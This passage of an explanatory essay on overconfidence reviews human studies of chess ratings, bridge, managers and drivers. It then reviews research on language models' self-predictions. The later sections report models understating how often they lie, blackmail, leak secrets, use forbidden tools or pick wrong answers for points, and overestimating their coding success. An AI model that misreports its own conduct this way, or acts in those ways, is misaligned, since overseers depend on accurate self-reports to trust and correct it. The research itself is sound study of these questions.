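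Other comparisons are consistent with the feedback explanation but don't prove it. Self-ratings matched performance better on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones (0.32 against 0.26), and better on simple tasks than on the most complex ones (0.32 against 0.20). They also matched better when the question was specific (0.28 against 0.18), perhaps because people can't define free-throw shooting to flatter themselves as easily as they can athletic ability. Meta-analyses that used only objective measures of performance averaged 0.30, compared with 0.22 for those that used only subjective ones. The figures for familiarity and complexity come from just two meta-analyses each, and Zell and Krizan did not test whether any of these differences were statistically significant.

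Self-ratings correlated with performance only slightly more strongly when people gave them after taking a test (0.29) than before (0.27). Zell and Krizan suggest that people's opinions of themselves affect how they experience a test, so that someone who thinks she is bad at maths finds the same test harder than someone who thinks she is good at it.

As they also point out, none of these correlations can show whether people overrate themselves.

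### Knowing one's record and expecting to beat it

In *Unskilled and optimistic*, Simons (2013) measured bias directly among players at a local bridge club over two months. They played duplicate bridge, in which different pairs play the same hands, so a pair can't blame a low score on poor cards. The players predicted their results before each session and afterwards learned how they had done and how accurate their predictions had been.

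The players knew how good they were compared with the rest of the club, and they remembered their own results without bias. Yet the players, especially the weaker ones, predicted better results than they got, even after seeing earlier predictions fail.

Knowing one's record is different from forecasting the next result. Suppose a player's scores have averaged 45% in a club where the average is 50%. She may know both figures and still predict 50% for tonight, because she has been practising or feels lucky. She would show no overplacement if asked how she ranks in the club, but her forecast for tonight would be five points above her record.

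The weaker bridge players knew they were less skilled and still overpredicted their results. This is a problem for Kruger and Dunning's claim that unskilled people overrate themselves because they can't tell that they are unskilled. Simons concludes that people can overpredict even when they know their own skill, and that the reason may sometimes be irrational optimism. He also cites research in which people based predictions of their own performance more on their aspirations than on their past results.

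Hope can inflate forecasts even when people aren't judging themselves. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, offered American football fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of one game. Some fans predicted their favourite team's game, and others predicted a game between two teams they were neutral about. Fans were optimistic about their favourite team even when the reward was $50. They presumably knew their team's record, and the $50 gave them a good reason to predict what they really believed.

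### Chess players and the ratings they think they deserve

One bridge club is a small sample, but Simons also worked on a much larger study of tournament chess players. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,388 rated players from 22 countries. (UCLA Anderson Review gives the number as 3,088.) The players were aged 5 to 88 and had an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience.

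Tournament chess players have official ratings, called Elo ratings. A player's rating rises when she scores better than expected against her opponents and falls when she scores worse. Young (2025), summarizing the research for the British Psychological Society, notes that tournaments display the ratings next to players' names and that players regularly discuss them. Chess meets all three conditions for visibility because the rules fix what counts as a win, anyone can check a player's rating, and the player has seen it herself.

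The researchers asked the players for their official rating, then for the rating that would reflect their true current ability. The players also predicted the results of imaginary ten-game matches against opponents with various ratings. On average, the players knew their official ratings but claimed to be 89 points better. About 57% thought their rating was too low, 29% thought it was accurate, and 14% thought it was too high.

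The Elo formula shows what 89 points means. If a player's rating is *d* points higher than her opponent's, then:

expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. When *d* is 0, the expected score is 0.5. When *d* is 89, it is 1 / (1 + 0.599), or about 0.63. Over ten games, a player who really was 89 points stronger than her opponent would expect to win by about 6¼ to 3¾.

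Heck and colleagues describe this as outscoring an equally rated opponent by "nearly 2 to 1". That is slightly generous, since the formula gives 1.67 to 1 and a ratio of 2 to 1 would require a lead of about 120 points. Match predictions were similarly optimistic. According to UCLA Anderson Review, players with average ratings expected to win six games out of ten against an equal, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. This agreement is useful because a player might take "true ability" to mean how well she plays on her best day, but the score of a match is harder to reinterpret.

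We can also compare the 89 points with the spread of ratings. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, a study of chess openings, gives the standard deviation of Elo ratings as 200 points. By that figure, the gap is 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move an average player from the 50th percentile to about the 67th. But the survey included everyone from young children to a grandmaster ranked 20th in the world, so its ratings may have varied more. If the standard deviation was 400, the same 89 points would take an average player only to the 59th percentile. (Neither figure is comparable with the dz of 0.78 for the better-than-average effect, which uses the spread of people's self-ratings rather than the spread of their abilities.)

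Low-rated players overrated themselves the most, and the top players' claims matched their ratings. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* links this to the Dunning-Kruger effect. Lack of expertise is a less convincing explanation here, because a player can read her own rating without understanding chess deeply, though it may well lead weak players to misjudge particular positions. Weaker players may have more room to imagine themselves improving. Regression to the mean could also contribute, since some players with low ratings have had bad luck.

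Unlike the students who expected to discuss their essay grades, the players didn't have to defend their self-ratings to anyone, because the surveys were anonymous. The results show that feedback alone doesn't eliminate inflated self-ratings, but they can't show how players would rate themselves if they had to give their names.

### Whether the ratings were out of date

Someone who has improved recently may deserve a higher rating than she has, because ratings take time to catch up. A typical updating rule is:

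new rating = old rating + *K* × (actual score − expected score)

*K* is a constant that determines how quickly ratings change. Chess organisations use different values, but 20 is common. Suppose a player is 89 points better than her rating and her opponents have the same official rating as she does. She should score about 0.63 per game when the formula predicts 0.5, so at first she gains about 2.5 points per game. She gains less as her rating rises, so it would take her about 25 games to close half the gap and about 50 to close three-quarters of it. An active player could play that many games in a year, but someone who enters two tournaments a year could not.

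Heck and colleagues checked the ratings a year later and found that only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed. Young gives a slightly different figure, about 8% after both six and twelve months. If the ratings had merely lagged behind the players' skill, the share should have grown between those two checks.

Even if every claim had been correct and everyone had played often enough for their ratings to catch up with their ability, only about half the players would have been at or above their claimed rating on any given day, because luck moves ratings up and down. The measure also counts a player who claimed 100 extra points and gained 80 as having failed. These are reasons to expect a share somewhat below half, but 11.3% is still very low.

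The explanation that ratings are slow to catch up with skill fits children and beginners best, because they can improve quickly, but these players had played in tournaments for almost 19 years on average. Heck and colleagues also found patterns consistent with overconfidence in every demographic group they examined.

Another, simpler objection to the players' claims is that Elo ratings depend on how players do against each other. If everyone in a closed group improved equally, they would beat each other as often as before, and their average rating would not change. A player who has studied hard may play better than last year and still not deserve a higher rating, because her opponents have been studying too. Players who overlook this are neglecting other people's ability, which is also why cyclists think they are better than average.

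### Managers and truck drivers

Few jobs give people feedback as clear as a chess rating. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022), a review of research on workers' beliefs, mentions clerical and technical staff at General Electric and engineers at high-tech companies who overestimated their performance relative to others. Those employees may not have known how well their colleagues were doing. Moore and Healy's model shows how people who lack this information can rank themselves too high without any wish to feel superior.

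Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied about 230 managers who each ran a store for the same food and beverage chain. Every quarter, the firm ranked them on profits, sales growth, customer service and a review by a regional manager, then sent each of them the complete ranking. The ranking also determined their bonuses, which typically added about 22% to their base pay for the quarter.

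The managers predicted how they would rank in the last quarter of 2015. The researchers compared each prediction with what the manager should have expected from her past rankings, because a prediction can turn out higher than the actual result through bad luck. By this standard, 48% of managers were overconfident and 21% underconfident. The average prediction was too high by half a quintile, or about ten places in a ranking of 100.

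This method largely answers Benoît and Dubra's objection that people may rank themselves highly because of the information they happen to have. The researchers could see the rankings, which were the main information the managers had. Managers might still have known something that the rankings didn't show, such as that a new assistant was unusually good. Huffman and colleagues tested this with a model in which managers had whatever private information would best explain their predictions. That information had to take an implausible form, and even then the model didn't fit the data well.

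Managers with a lot of experience were about as overconfident as the rest, which is hard to explain if they learned rationally from their results. Suppose that a new manager places herself one quintile too high and trusts this opinion as much as she would trust four quarters of results. After *n* quarters, the average error remaining should be:

remaining error = 4 / (4 + *n*) quintiles

The manager should have lost half of her overconfidence after one year and three-quarters of it after three. A more stubborn manager would take longer but should still improve.

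The managers also recalled their second-quarter rank, which they had learned about two months earlier. The best performers remembered theirs quite accurately. Those below the very top made substantial mistakes, mostly in their own favour, and managers with flattering memories were especially likely to make overconfident predictions. Simple forgetting doesn't explain this well. Top performers could only err by guessing too low, so forgetting should have made them underestimate their rank. However, the firm held parties for highly ranked managers, which may have made good results easier to remember for reasons unrelated to vanity.

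Hoffman and Burks (2020), in *Worker overconfidence*, found a similar persistence with a simpler measure, truck drivers' weekly predictions of their own productivity. Over two years, the drivers systematically predicted more than they achieved, and experience did not eliminate the overprediction. The predictions were still informative, since drivers who expected to cover more miles did cover more. At a second firm, paying drivers for accurate predictions did not eliminate it either.

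The truckers overestimated their own output, whereas the store managers overestimated how they ranked against others. Together, the findings support the view that optimism persists, but only the managers' predictions bear directly on the better-than-average effect.

### Good news and bad news

People could stay overconfident by believing good results and explaining away bad ones. Grossman and Owens (2011) tested for this in *An Unlucky Feeling*. Participants took a ten-question logic quiz and stated how likely they thought they were to have earned each possible score from 0 to 10. Each then received a slip of paper showing their true score plus or minus a random error of up to two points, and stated their beliefs again. A comparison group did the same for another participant's score.

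Because all five errors (−2, −1, 0, 1 and 2) were equally likely, we can work out what a rational person should conclude. Suppose someone thinks she scored 6, 7 or 8, each with a probability of one-third, and her slip shows 5. Her score must be between 3 and 7, so she can rule out 8. She should now consider 6 and 7 equally likely, which lowers her average estimate from 7 to 6.5, and conclude that the number on the slip was one or two points too low.

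Someone who blames a bad result on luck may therefore be reasoning correctly from an initial opinion of themselves that was too high. Grossman and Owens found roughly this pattern. On average, participants overestimated their own scores and thought their feedback had been unlucky, but they showed no such bias about other people's scores. They responded slightly more strongly to the feedback than they should have, and most responded about equally to good and bad news. Their overestimation dropped sharply after they saw the feedback.

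The participants then took a second, very similar quiz. Before it started, those estimating their own scores were almost as overconfident as they had been before the first quiz, while those estimating someone else's score no longer overestimated on average. People seem to have learned how they had done on one quiz without learning much about how good they were at such quizzes. This resembles Klein and Buckingham's finding that people admit to having performed badly but play down what this implies about their ability.

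Other experiments have found that people treat good and bad news differently. In one by Eil and Rao, described by Grossman and Owens, participants estimated their rank in intelligence and attractiveness, then responded more to good news than to bad. Huffman and colleagues list several later studies and call the results mixed. One possible reason for the differing results is that Eil and Rao asked about ranks while Grossman and Owens asked about scores. A low rank is a comparison with other people, which may be more painful or easier to dispute. The experiments also used different kinds of feedback, so this explanation is uncertain.

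Even someone who treats good and bad news alike at any given moment may drift upwards. In *A newly detected bias in self-evaluation*, researchers found that people became less sensitive to feedback as their opinion of themselves rose. Suppose that a woman rates herself 50 out of 100 and moves by half the size of any feedback she gets. At 55 she would move by only 40% of it, and at 45 by 60%. She then receives one piece of good news and one piece of bad news, each worth 10 points:

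| Order | After the first piece | After the second piece |
|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 50 + 5 = 55 | 55 − 4 = 51 |
| Bad, then good | 50 − 5 = 45 | 45 + 6 = 51 |

She ends up a point higher in both cases, although the good and bad news cancel out. The real effect was much smaller than in this example. Among participants who trusted the feedback highly, it was around 1% of the size of the feedback. It could add up over many rounds of feedback, but it is too small to be the main reason people overrate themselves.

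### Why optimism outlasts the results

Flattering memory is a good explanation for the store managers, and it may also apply to investors. In a study of about 900 investors, Fernbach and Walters (2021) found that participants remembered their past investments as doing better than they did, which the researchers believe makes them overconfident about future ones. Conlon, an economist, notes that biased expectations about the future often come with similar biases about the past.

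Huffman and colleagues cite an experiment by Zimmermann in which people accurately remembered feedback about their cognitive ability immediately after receiving it, but had biased memories a month later. Frequent reminders should help if this forgetting causes overconfidence. Bridge players remembered their results without bias and chess players could state their ratings, but both were still overconfident, so overconfidence doesn't require flattering memories. Even where the two occur together, the memories may not always be the cause. A manager who has forgotten her rank might guess it from her general opinion of herself, in which case her overconfidence produced the false memory.

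Expected improvement explains the bridge players' predictions more easily than the chess players' self-ratings. The bridge players could accept their record and still expect to do better that night. The explanation also fits the truck drivers, who may have treated their predictions partly as targets. It fits the chess players less well because the researchers asked about their current ability. They would have to believe that they had already improved and that their ratings did not yet reflect it. A player can believe this for years if she always thinks her latest improvement is too recent to show in her rating.

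Noisy results make all these beliefs harder to correct. Suppose a bridge player's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 8 points. If she predicts 55% every time, she will reach or beat her prediction in about 27% of sessions, and she can remember those sessions as proof of what she can do. Over 20 sessions, however, her average is unlikely to be more than 4 points from 50%, so by then she should notice that her predictions are too high. Noise can slow learning, but it can't explain why the mistakes are mostly in one direction.

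Each of these explanations may cover only some cases. The bridge and chess results make it unlikely that memory explains everything, and the experiments on updating make it unlikely that people always dismiss bad news. Across the cases, people can accept a past result without letting it determine what they expect next or what they think they are capable of.

Overconfidence may also persist partly because confident people are more likely to stay. Hoffman and Burks found that drivers who expected to be more productive were less likely to quit, other things being equal. If the same is true of store managers, those with modest expectations are more likely to leave, and the experienced managers who remain are unusually confident. Individual managers could then become more realistic over time even though experienced managers as a group looked no more realistic than new ones. Chess players who accept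 that they will never improve may also be more likely to stop playing in tournaments. This wouldn't make the remaining players' claims correct, but it would mean that feedback works better than a survey of them suggests.

### How much feedback removes

In some experiments, better information reduced overconfidence. *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* describes one in which 18 people learned by trial and error which options paid best and rated how sure they were of each choice. When they were trying to win money and saw only the result of the option they had picked, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 14 percentage points. The gap was 2.5 points when they also saw what the other option would have paid. The sample is tiny, and the experiment measured certainty about individual choices rather than how people rank themselves, but it suggests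 that the kind of feedback matters.

Feedback can also lower people's confidence in their correct answers. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 doctors in training diagnosed patients from written cases, and about half of them received feedback. The doctors were somewhat overconfident on average, and feedback did not significantly change this. In an exploratory analysis, those who received feedback were less sure of their correct diagnoses than the others were, but about equally sure of their wrong ones, so feedback doesn't seem to have helped them recognise their mistakes.

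Studies of students have been similarly disappointing. *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers’ self-efficacy* reports that student teachers who overrated their work the first time tended to do so again, whether the feedback in between had been too kind or too harsh. *Computer Self-Efficacy and Reactions to Feedback*, which examined overconfident students making decisions on a computer, also found no clear benefit from feedback. A few rounds of comments in a course are much weaker feedback than years of published ratings, so these results alone would be limited evidence, but they make it harder to argue that the chess players were an exception.

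Heck and colleagues had no comparison group of tournament players without ratings, so it is still unclear how much inflation the chess ratings removed. The 89-point error could be what remains of a much larger one, or players could have acquired it after they took up the game. *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes research by Sanchez and Dunning in which complete beginners were not overconfident but became so after a little experience, and their skill caught up only later. The participants in Korbmacher and colleagues' study, most of whom had presumably never had a rating, placed themselves below the middle at chess. To measure the effect of ratings, researchers would have to follow new players from their first tournament and withhold ratings from some of them.

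## What language models say about themselves compared with AI in general

Unlike a tournament chess player, who can look up her rating, a language model usually starts a conversation with no record of how it behaved in earlier ones. If someone asks how often it gives in to users who wrongly contradict it, it may still give a sensible answer, because some of the text it learned from describes how AI assistants behave.

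A language model's answer about itself can be right without being about that model in particular. Suppose a newly qualified nurse who has never worked a night shift predicts that she will be slowest at four in the morning. She is probably right, but the same prediction would be just as accurate for any other nurse. To find out whether she knows anything about herself in particular, we could also ask her about nurses in general and see which answer better predicts her own work.

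Researchers can ask a language model the same question about itself and about AI agents in general. The question about AI agents in general is called a generic-agent control, and using it is the closest AI counterpart to asking people to rate themselves and the average peer separately. If the model's answer about itself predicts its behaviour better than its answer about AI agents in general, the model may have some self-knowledge. If its answer about itself is more flattering, the model is rating itself above other AI.

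### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used this control in nine evaluations of model behavior, such as whether models lie under pressure. They tested twelve model entries from six companies. Six were smaller models, and the other six were three leading models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each run with and without step-by-step reasoning.

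The evaluation of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with users even when they are wrong, shows how the method works:

1. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of many exam subjects.
2. Whenever it answers correctly, a scripted user insists that another option is right. The share of correct answers that the model then abandons is its measured rate for that subject.
3. Separately, the model reads a description of the situation and predicts in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer.
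4. The researchers correlate the predicted rates with the measured ones across 23 subjects that they had set aside for the final test.

For example, if a model gets 15 questions right in one subject and abandons 6 of those answers, its rate is 40%, so a prediction of 0% would be 40 points too low. If it predicts 0% for every subject, its predictions also don't show where it is most likely to give in.

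Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, predicted that it would give in 0% of the time on every subject. In the subject Blandfort and Pawar use as an example, it also predicted 0% for a capable AI assistant. When Llama saw the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.20. The average measured rate of the other models correlated with Llama's behaviour at 0.37, so it was a better guide to where Llama would give in than Llama's own predictions.

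### Accuracy without self-knowledge

Across all nine evaluations, the average correlations with a model's measured behaviour were:

| What the models had to go on | Answers about itself | Answers about AI in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact questions or scenarios | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

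Showing the models the exact material helped, but asking them about themselves rather than about AI in general did not. This suggests that the models said little about themselves that they wouldn't have said about any AI. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the generic question is better.

The last column slightly overstates the result, because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors. Comparing one model's answers at a time is fairer. When a model was shown the exact material, its predictions about itself correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

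This would be unremarkable if all models behaved alike, since there would be nothing for a model to know about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the behaviour in each evaluation was specific to the model:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that errors in measuring the rates would allow. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 0.56. For exam scores it was only about 0.04, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. It was about 0.97 for breaking company policy while working as an airline's customer service agent. A model with self-knowledge had plenty of room to show it there, but self-descriptions correlated with behaviour at just 0.01. (That evaluation had only seven situations to rank in the final test,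 so the figure is imprecise.)

Showing models their own measured rates in other situations raised the correlation slightly, from 0.04 to 0.19. But Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the models under test, reached 0.28 from the same records. In a further check, the smaller models predicted their own behaviour from their own records no better than they predicted other models' behaviour from those models' records.

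The leading models described themselves no more accurately than the smaller ones did, although the estimate is too rough to rule out a small improvement. Training Llama on examples of its own responses raised the share of correct predictions about features of its next answer from 46% to 74%, but barely changed the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations, which went from 0.18 to 0.19.

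The generic version of the question had an extra introduction, and the description of the situation still addressed the model as "you", so a model might have answered as if the question were about itself. Blandfort and Pawar tested this on the six smaller models by rewriting the descriptions so that "you" appeared only in the final question, if at all. Answers about the model then correlated with its behaviour at 0.07, and answers about AI in general at 0.06. With the exact material, the figures were 0.37 and 0.38.

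### Less harm and slightly higher scores

Naming the model made little difference to accuracy but changed how high or low the predictions were. The next table shows how many percentage points they were above or below the model's measured rate. The first three columns of figures come from models that read only a description.

| Behaviour | About itself | About AI in general | Gap | Gap with the exact material |
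|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when a user objects | −8 | +5 | −13 | −8 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | −2 | +31 | −32 | −5 |
| Breaking an airline's policy for a customer | −12 | −5 | −6 | −8 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | −42 | −35 | −6 | −11 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 | −13 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | −33 | −17 | −17 | −15 |
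| Handing a customer over to a human | −38 | −11 | −27 | −5 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | −8 | −15 | +7 | +2 |
| Treating demographic groups differently | −2 | −5 | +3 | 0 |

(Gaps can differ by a point from the columns beside them because of rounding. The last row measures a difference between groups, which has no flattering direction.)

The first six behaviours are harmful, and on average the models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general. The gap was 9 points with the exact material. For exam questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so both differences make the model look better.

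Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after they had seen the test results. They had committed in advance to only one claim, that self-predictions would not exceed the measured rates on average in any of the evaluations they had used to tune their methods. That claim held. The gaps on harmful behaviour are consistent enough that they are probably not due to chance, but they need a planned replication.

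Models can also predict better behavior from themselves than from AI in general without self-enhancement. When asked about choosing wrong answers to earn points, the models were almost exactly right about themselves on average, and the 32-point gap arose because they expected far worse of AI in general. With forbidden tools, they predicted much better behavior from themselves than they showed, but most of that error also appeared in their predictions about AI in general. The clearest cases of self-enhancement are lying and blackmail, where the models predicted too little from AI in general and even less from themselves. Lying is not a consistent case, though, because the models overestimated how often they would lie by 15 points when they saw the exact material.

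The exam results resemble Moore and Healy's findings on easy quizzes. Given a description of the exam, the models predicted scores for themselves that were 8 points too low, but still higher than their predictions for AI in general. This doesn't prove overplacement, because the models may be better than "capable AI agents in general", a vague group whose scores nobody measured.

The models claimed a larger advantage in good conduct than in knowledge, which resembles the Muhammad Ali effect, but the ease of checking exam answers may not explain the difference. Software could detect a broken airline policy, or the choice of a wrong answer for points, as reliably as a wrong exam answer. The gap for airline policy was about the same size as the gap for exam answers, while the gap for choosing a wrong answer for points was the largest. The study also didn't vary whether the models expected anyone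 to check their predictions, so it can't show whether checkability matters.

### Verbosity and the visibility account

If visibility made self-reports more accurate, models should describe themselves best on qualities that others can count. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (Contreras, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Earlier studies had mostly given models personality tests designed for people, so a mismatch between self-reports and behaviour might only have meant that human traits don't suit machines. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about language models' own behaviour, such as giving more background than a user asked for, and put each item to 25 models 30 times.

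The answers to the 240 agree-or-disagree items formed five groups: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness (caution and refusing requests) and verbosity. The models described themselves very consistently. Contreras then collected 2,500 of their replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 from all 25 models.

Self-reports and human ratings were nearly unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.09 across the five qualities (−0.01 in an earlier version of the paper). Among the nine models Contreras describes in more detail, the two were unrelated or inversely related on every quality except verbosity. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reports, for example, placed it slightly below the average model in guardedness, but human raters considered it the most guarded of the nine.

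Noise in the human ratings limits how high any of these correlations could have been. Contreras puts the limit between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the quality, so noise alone doesn't explain an average so close to zero. The format of the questions may be part of the reason, because the models' ranking changed when they chose between responses to a scenario instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement.

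For verbosity, the correlation was 0.40, but the confidence interval included zero, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of this size would take about 50 models. The result is consistent with the visibility account, since anyone can count words. However, even if none of the five self-reports were related to behaviour, verbosity would have the highest correlation a fifth of the time by chance.

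The models' self-reports of verbosity also correlated at only 0.12 with the actual number of words in their replies. If self-reports were more accurate for verbosity because words can be counted, they should have matched the word count at least as well as they matched people's impressions. Human raters judged guardedness more reliably than verbosity, yet the models' descriptions of their guardedness did not match the ratings, so a model can evidently misdescribe a quality that is plain to observers.

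The three meanings of "visible" help explain why. Others can count the words in a model's replies, but each model answered each item in a fresh conversation and had no feedback on the length of its other replies. A better test would show some models their average word counts before they answered.

Contreras deliberately left out items that compared a model with other models, and a high verbosity score isn't clearly flattering. Even a firm result for verbosity would therefore show only how accurate the models' self-ratings are, so the study can't show whether models exaggerate hidden qualities more than visible ones.

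### Altruism claimed and altruism chosen

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) directly measures how much language models overstate their altruism. Across 24 models, the self-ratings put altruism at 77.5%, but the models behaved altruistically only 65.6% of the time. For 18 of them, the self-rating exceeded the behaviour by more than 5 percentage points.

The two percentages don't measure the same thing, however. The first comes from 15 statements, which the models rated from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement). Andric converted the average with this formula:

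claimed altruism = (average rating − 1) / 6

The average self-rating was 5.65, which converts to 77.5%. The other number, 12 points away, is the share of altruistic choices in 17 dilemmas with two options each. The two numbers measure different things, since a model that moderately agrees that it encourages generosity has not predicted that it will choose the generous option 77.5% of the time.

Many of the dilemmas were also more extreme than the statements. For example, one statement is that the model usually encourages small favours that require little sacrifice from the user, while in one dilemma a friend with $100 must either keep all of it or donate all of it. A model could truthfully agree with the statement and still advise the friend to keep the money. With milder dilemmas, the share of altruistic choices might have exceeded 77.5%. In a pilot study with a third, balanced option, every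 model chose that option every time.

Some of the claimed altruism could come from a habit of agreeing, because agreement counted as selfish for only three of the 15 statements. After Andric reversed the scores for those three, a model that answered 6 to everything would average (12 × 6 + 3 × 2) / 15 = 5.2, which would count as 70% altruistic. A model that answered 7 to everything would score 80%.

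The dilemmas asked the models to advise a friend, which Andric notes is different from choosing for oneself. Many of the statements also concern the advice a model gives, so this difference matters less for the comparison. But neither percentage shows how much a model would itself give up for others, if that idea makes sense for a language model.

Comparing models with each other is safer because it doesn't require the two scales to match. Grok 4 Fast scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on claimed altruism (89% against 81%) but much lower on chosen altruism (56% against 85%). Rescaling the scores would not remove this reversal. Across all 24 models, claims and choices correlated at 0.36, which was not statistically significant. Models' claims therefore poorly predict which models will choose altruistically, but the study provides only weak evidence that models overrate themselves on average.

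Andric didn't ask the models how altruistic AI models are in general. Without that control, we can't tell whether the models were overrating themselves in particular or repeating a favourable view of AI assistants.

### Explanations that need no motive

At least three explanations for these results don't require the model to want anything.

The models may have learned about AI assistants from human writing. Since they learn from much the same text, this would explain why their self-descriptions resemble each other. In the evaluation of how models treat demographic groups, the smaller models' self-reports correlated at 0.74 with each other but at 0.35 with each model's own behaviour. Learning from human writing doesn't explain why a model predicts less harm from itself than from AI in general, since both answers should draw on the same text.

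That gap could arise because developers usually train a model further, after it has learned from text, to give answers that people prefer. People would presumably rather hear an assistant rule out blackmail than estimate how often it would commit it, and this training doesn't normally check the answer against how the model has actually behaved. Contreras found that all 25 models rejected a deferential description of themselves, with scores of at most 1.98 out of 5, even though the items avoided self-critical wording. None of these three studies tested the explanation directly by asking models the same questions before and after the later training.

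The third explanation is that models avoid stating a rate that would make them look bad. Blandfort and Pawar found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted it would choose the higher-scoring option 75% of the time. When a fuller description made clear that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to 0%. Across the models tested, the added information tended to make them deny the behaviour rather than predict it more accurately.

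This could mean that the models have an accurate estimate but withhold it. To check, the researchers used a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The model reads a list of behaviours and reports how many it would engage in, but not which ones. The researchers then compare this number with the one it gives for the same list without the sensitive behaviour. Since neither number alone shows whether the model would engage in that behaviour, the comparison should reveal an estimate it would otherwise withhold. The estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with measured behaviour. Phrasing the question in slang produced informative answers about forbidden tools from one model, but not from the others.

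A simpler possibility is that models answer "would you" questions by stating a policy. A model that answers "I would not" may be stating an intention, like a person who says she would return a lost wallet. When the smaller models answered from a description, 72% of their answers about themselves were exactly 0, compared with 49% of their answers about AI in general. Such statements make poor forecasts, but they need not come from a wish to look good. This explanation also fits the large gap for handing customers over to a human, which isn't harmful but which a model might treat as a failure to do its job. It doesn't explain the slightly higher exam predictions.

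Training and policy statements seem to explain the lower rates of harm better than a self-enhancement motive does. A model with that motive should rate itself more favourably than other models. Blandfort and Pawar asked the six smaller models about each other by name, and for forbidden tools they predicted 0% for every model, including competitors. This is evidence against the motive, but not decisive, because a model that predicts 0% for the others can't predict a lower rate for itself. Exam scores leave more room for favouritism. The researchers asked about those by name too, but they report only how well each model ranked the subjects, not whether it predicted higher scores for itself than for its rivals.

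## How AI systems estimate their own success on tasks that can be checked

A computer can check code in seconds by running tests, but the model that wrote the code may never receive the results. Coding tasks are therefore useful for studying whether checkability alone, without feedback, keeps self-ratings accurate.

Feedback can reach a model in several ways. Developers can grade its attempts during training and adjust it to succeed more often, but the model keeps no record of the grades. Users can include earlier results in its context, the text it reads before it answers, but those results affect only that conversation. A model that uses tools can also run its own code and read the error messages, which show whether the code runs but not whether it would pass tests the model can't see.

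Researchers usually compare a model's predicted success rate with its actual one. This measures overestimation, not how the model ranks itself against others.

### Predictions before the work starts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving each task in one attempt, without first solving it. The researchers warned the models that failing a task they had expected to solve would be "a very costly mistake". The models then tried the tasks in separate conversations.

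Every model overestimated its success rate. More capable Claude models overestimated less, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Most models still estimated a higher chance of success on tasks they could solve than on tasks they couldn't.

The warning resembles telling students they will have to defend their grades, but every model received it, so we can't tell whether it lowered the estimates. The researchers also switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before making its prediction.

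Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked for the same kind of prediction on tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer, such as configuring a system or repairing code. They compared GLM-5.2, a leading model, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device:

| Model | Success rate, easier set | Overestimation | Success rate, harder set | Overestimation |
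|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

The models predicted lower success rates on the harder set. Qwen's actual success rate was 20 points lower on that set, and its predictions were about 17 points lower. Its main error was that its predictions were much too high on both sets.

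The models seem to have been worse at estimating their own limits. On one of the harder tasks, Qwen and GLM both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. This is one example, but it is what we'd expect if the estimates depended more on how the task looked than on which model was attempting it.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models could either answer a question or delegate it, every model chose to answer more questions than it got right. This is weaker evidence of overestimation than it seems, because a model that correctly gives itself a 60% chance on every question might reasonably try them all and get 40% wrong. For the same reason, a majority of drivers can rationally claim to be above average.

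### Learning from failed contracts

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave the models feedback. They offered each model nine coding contracts, one after another. For each contract, the model read the task, stated its chance of solving it, and accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The model learned the result of every contract it accepted, and all earlier contracts stayed in its context. The researchers also told the model in its instructions that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence.

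The researchers built 512 of these sequences, mixing tasks that all the models could solve with tasks that none could, so that each contract had a 50% chance of being solvable. They adjusted the sequences slightly for two models released later. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would earn nothing on average.

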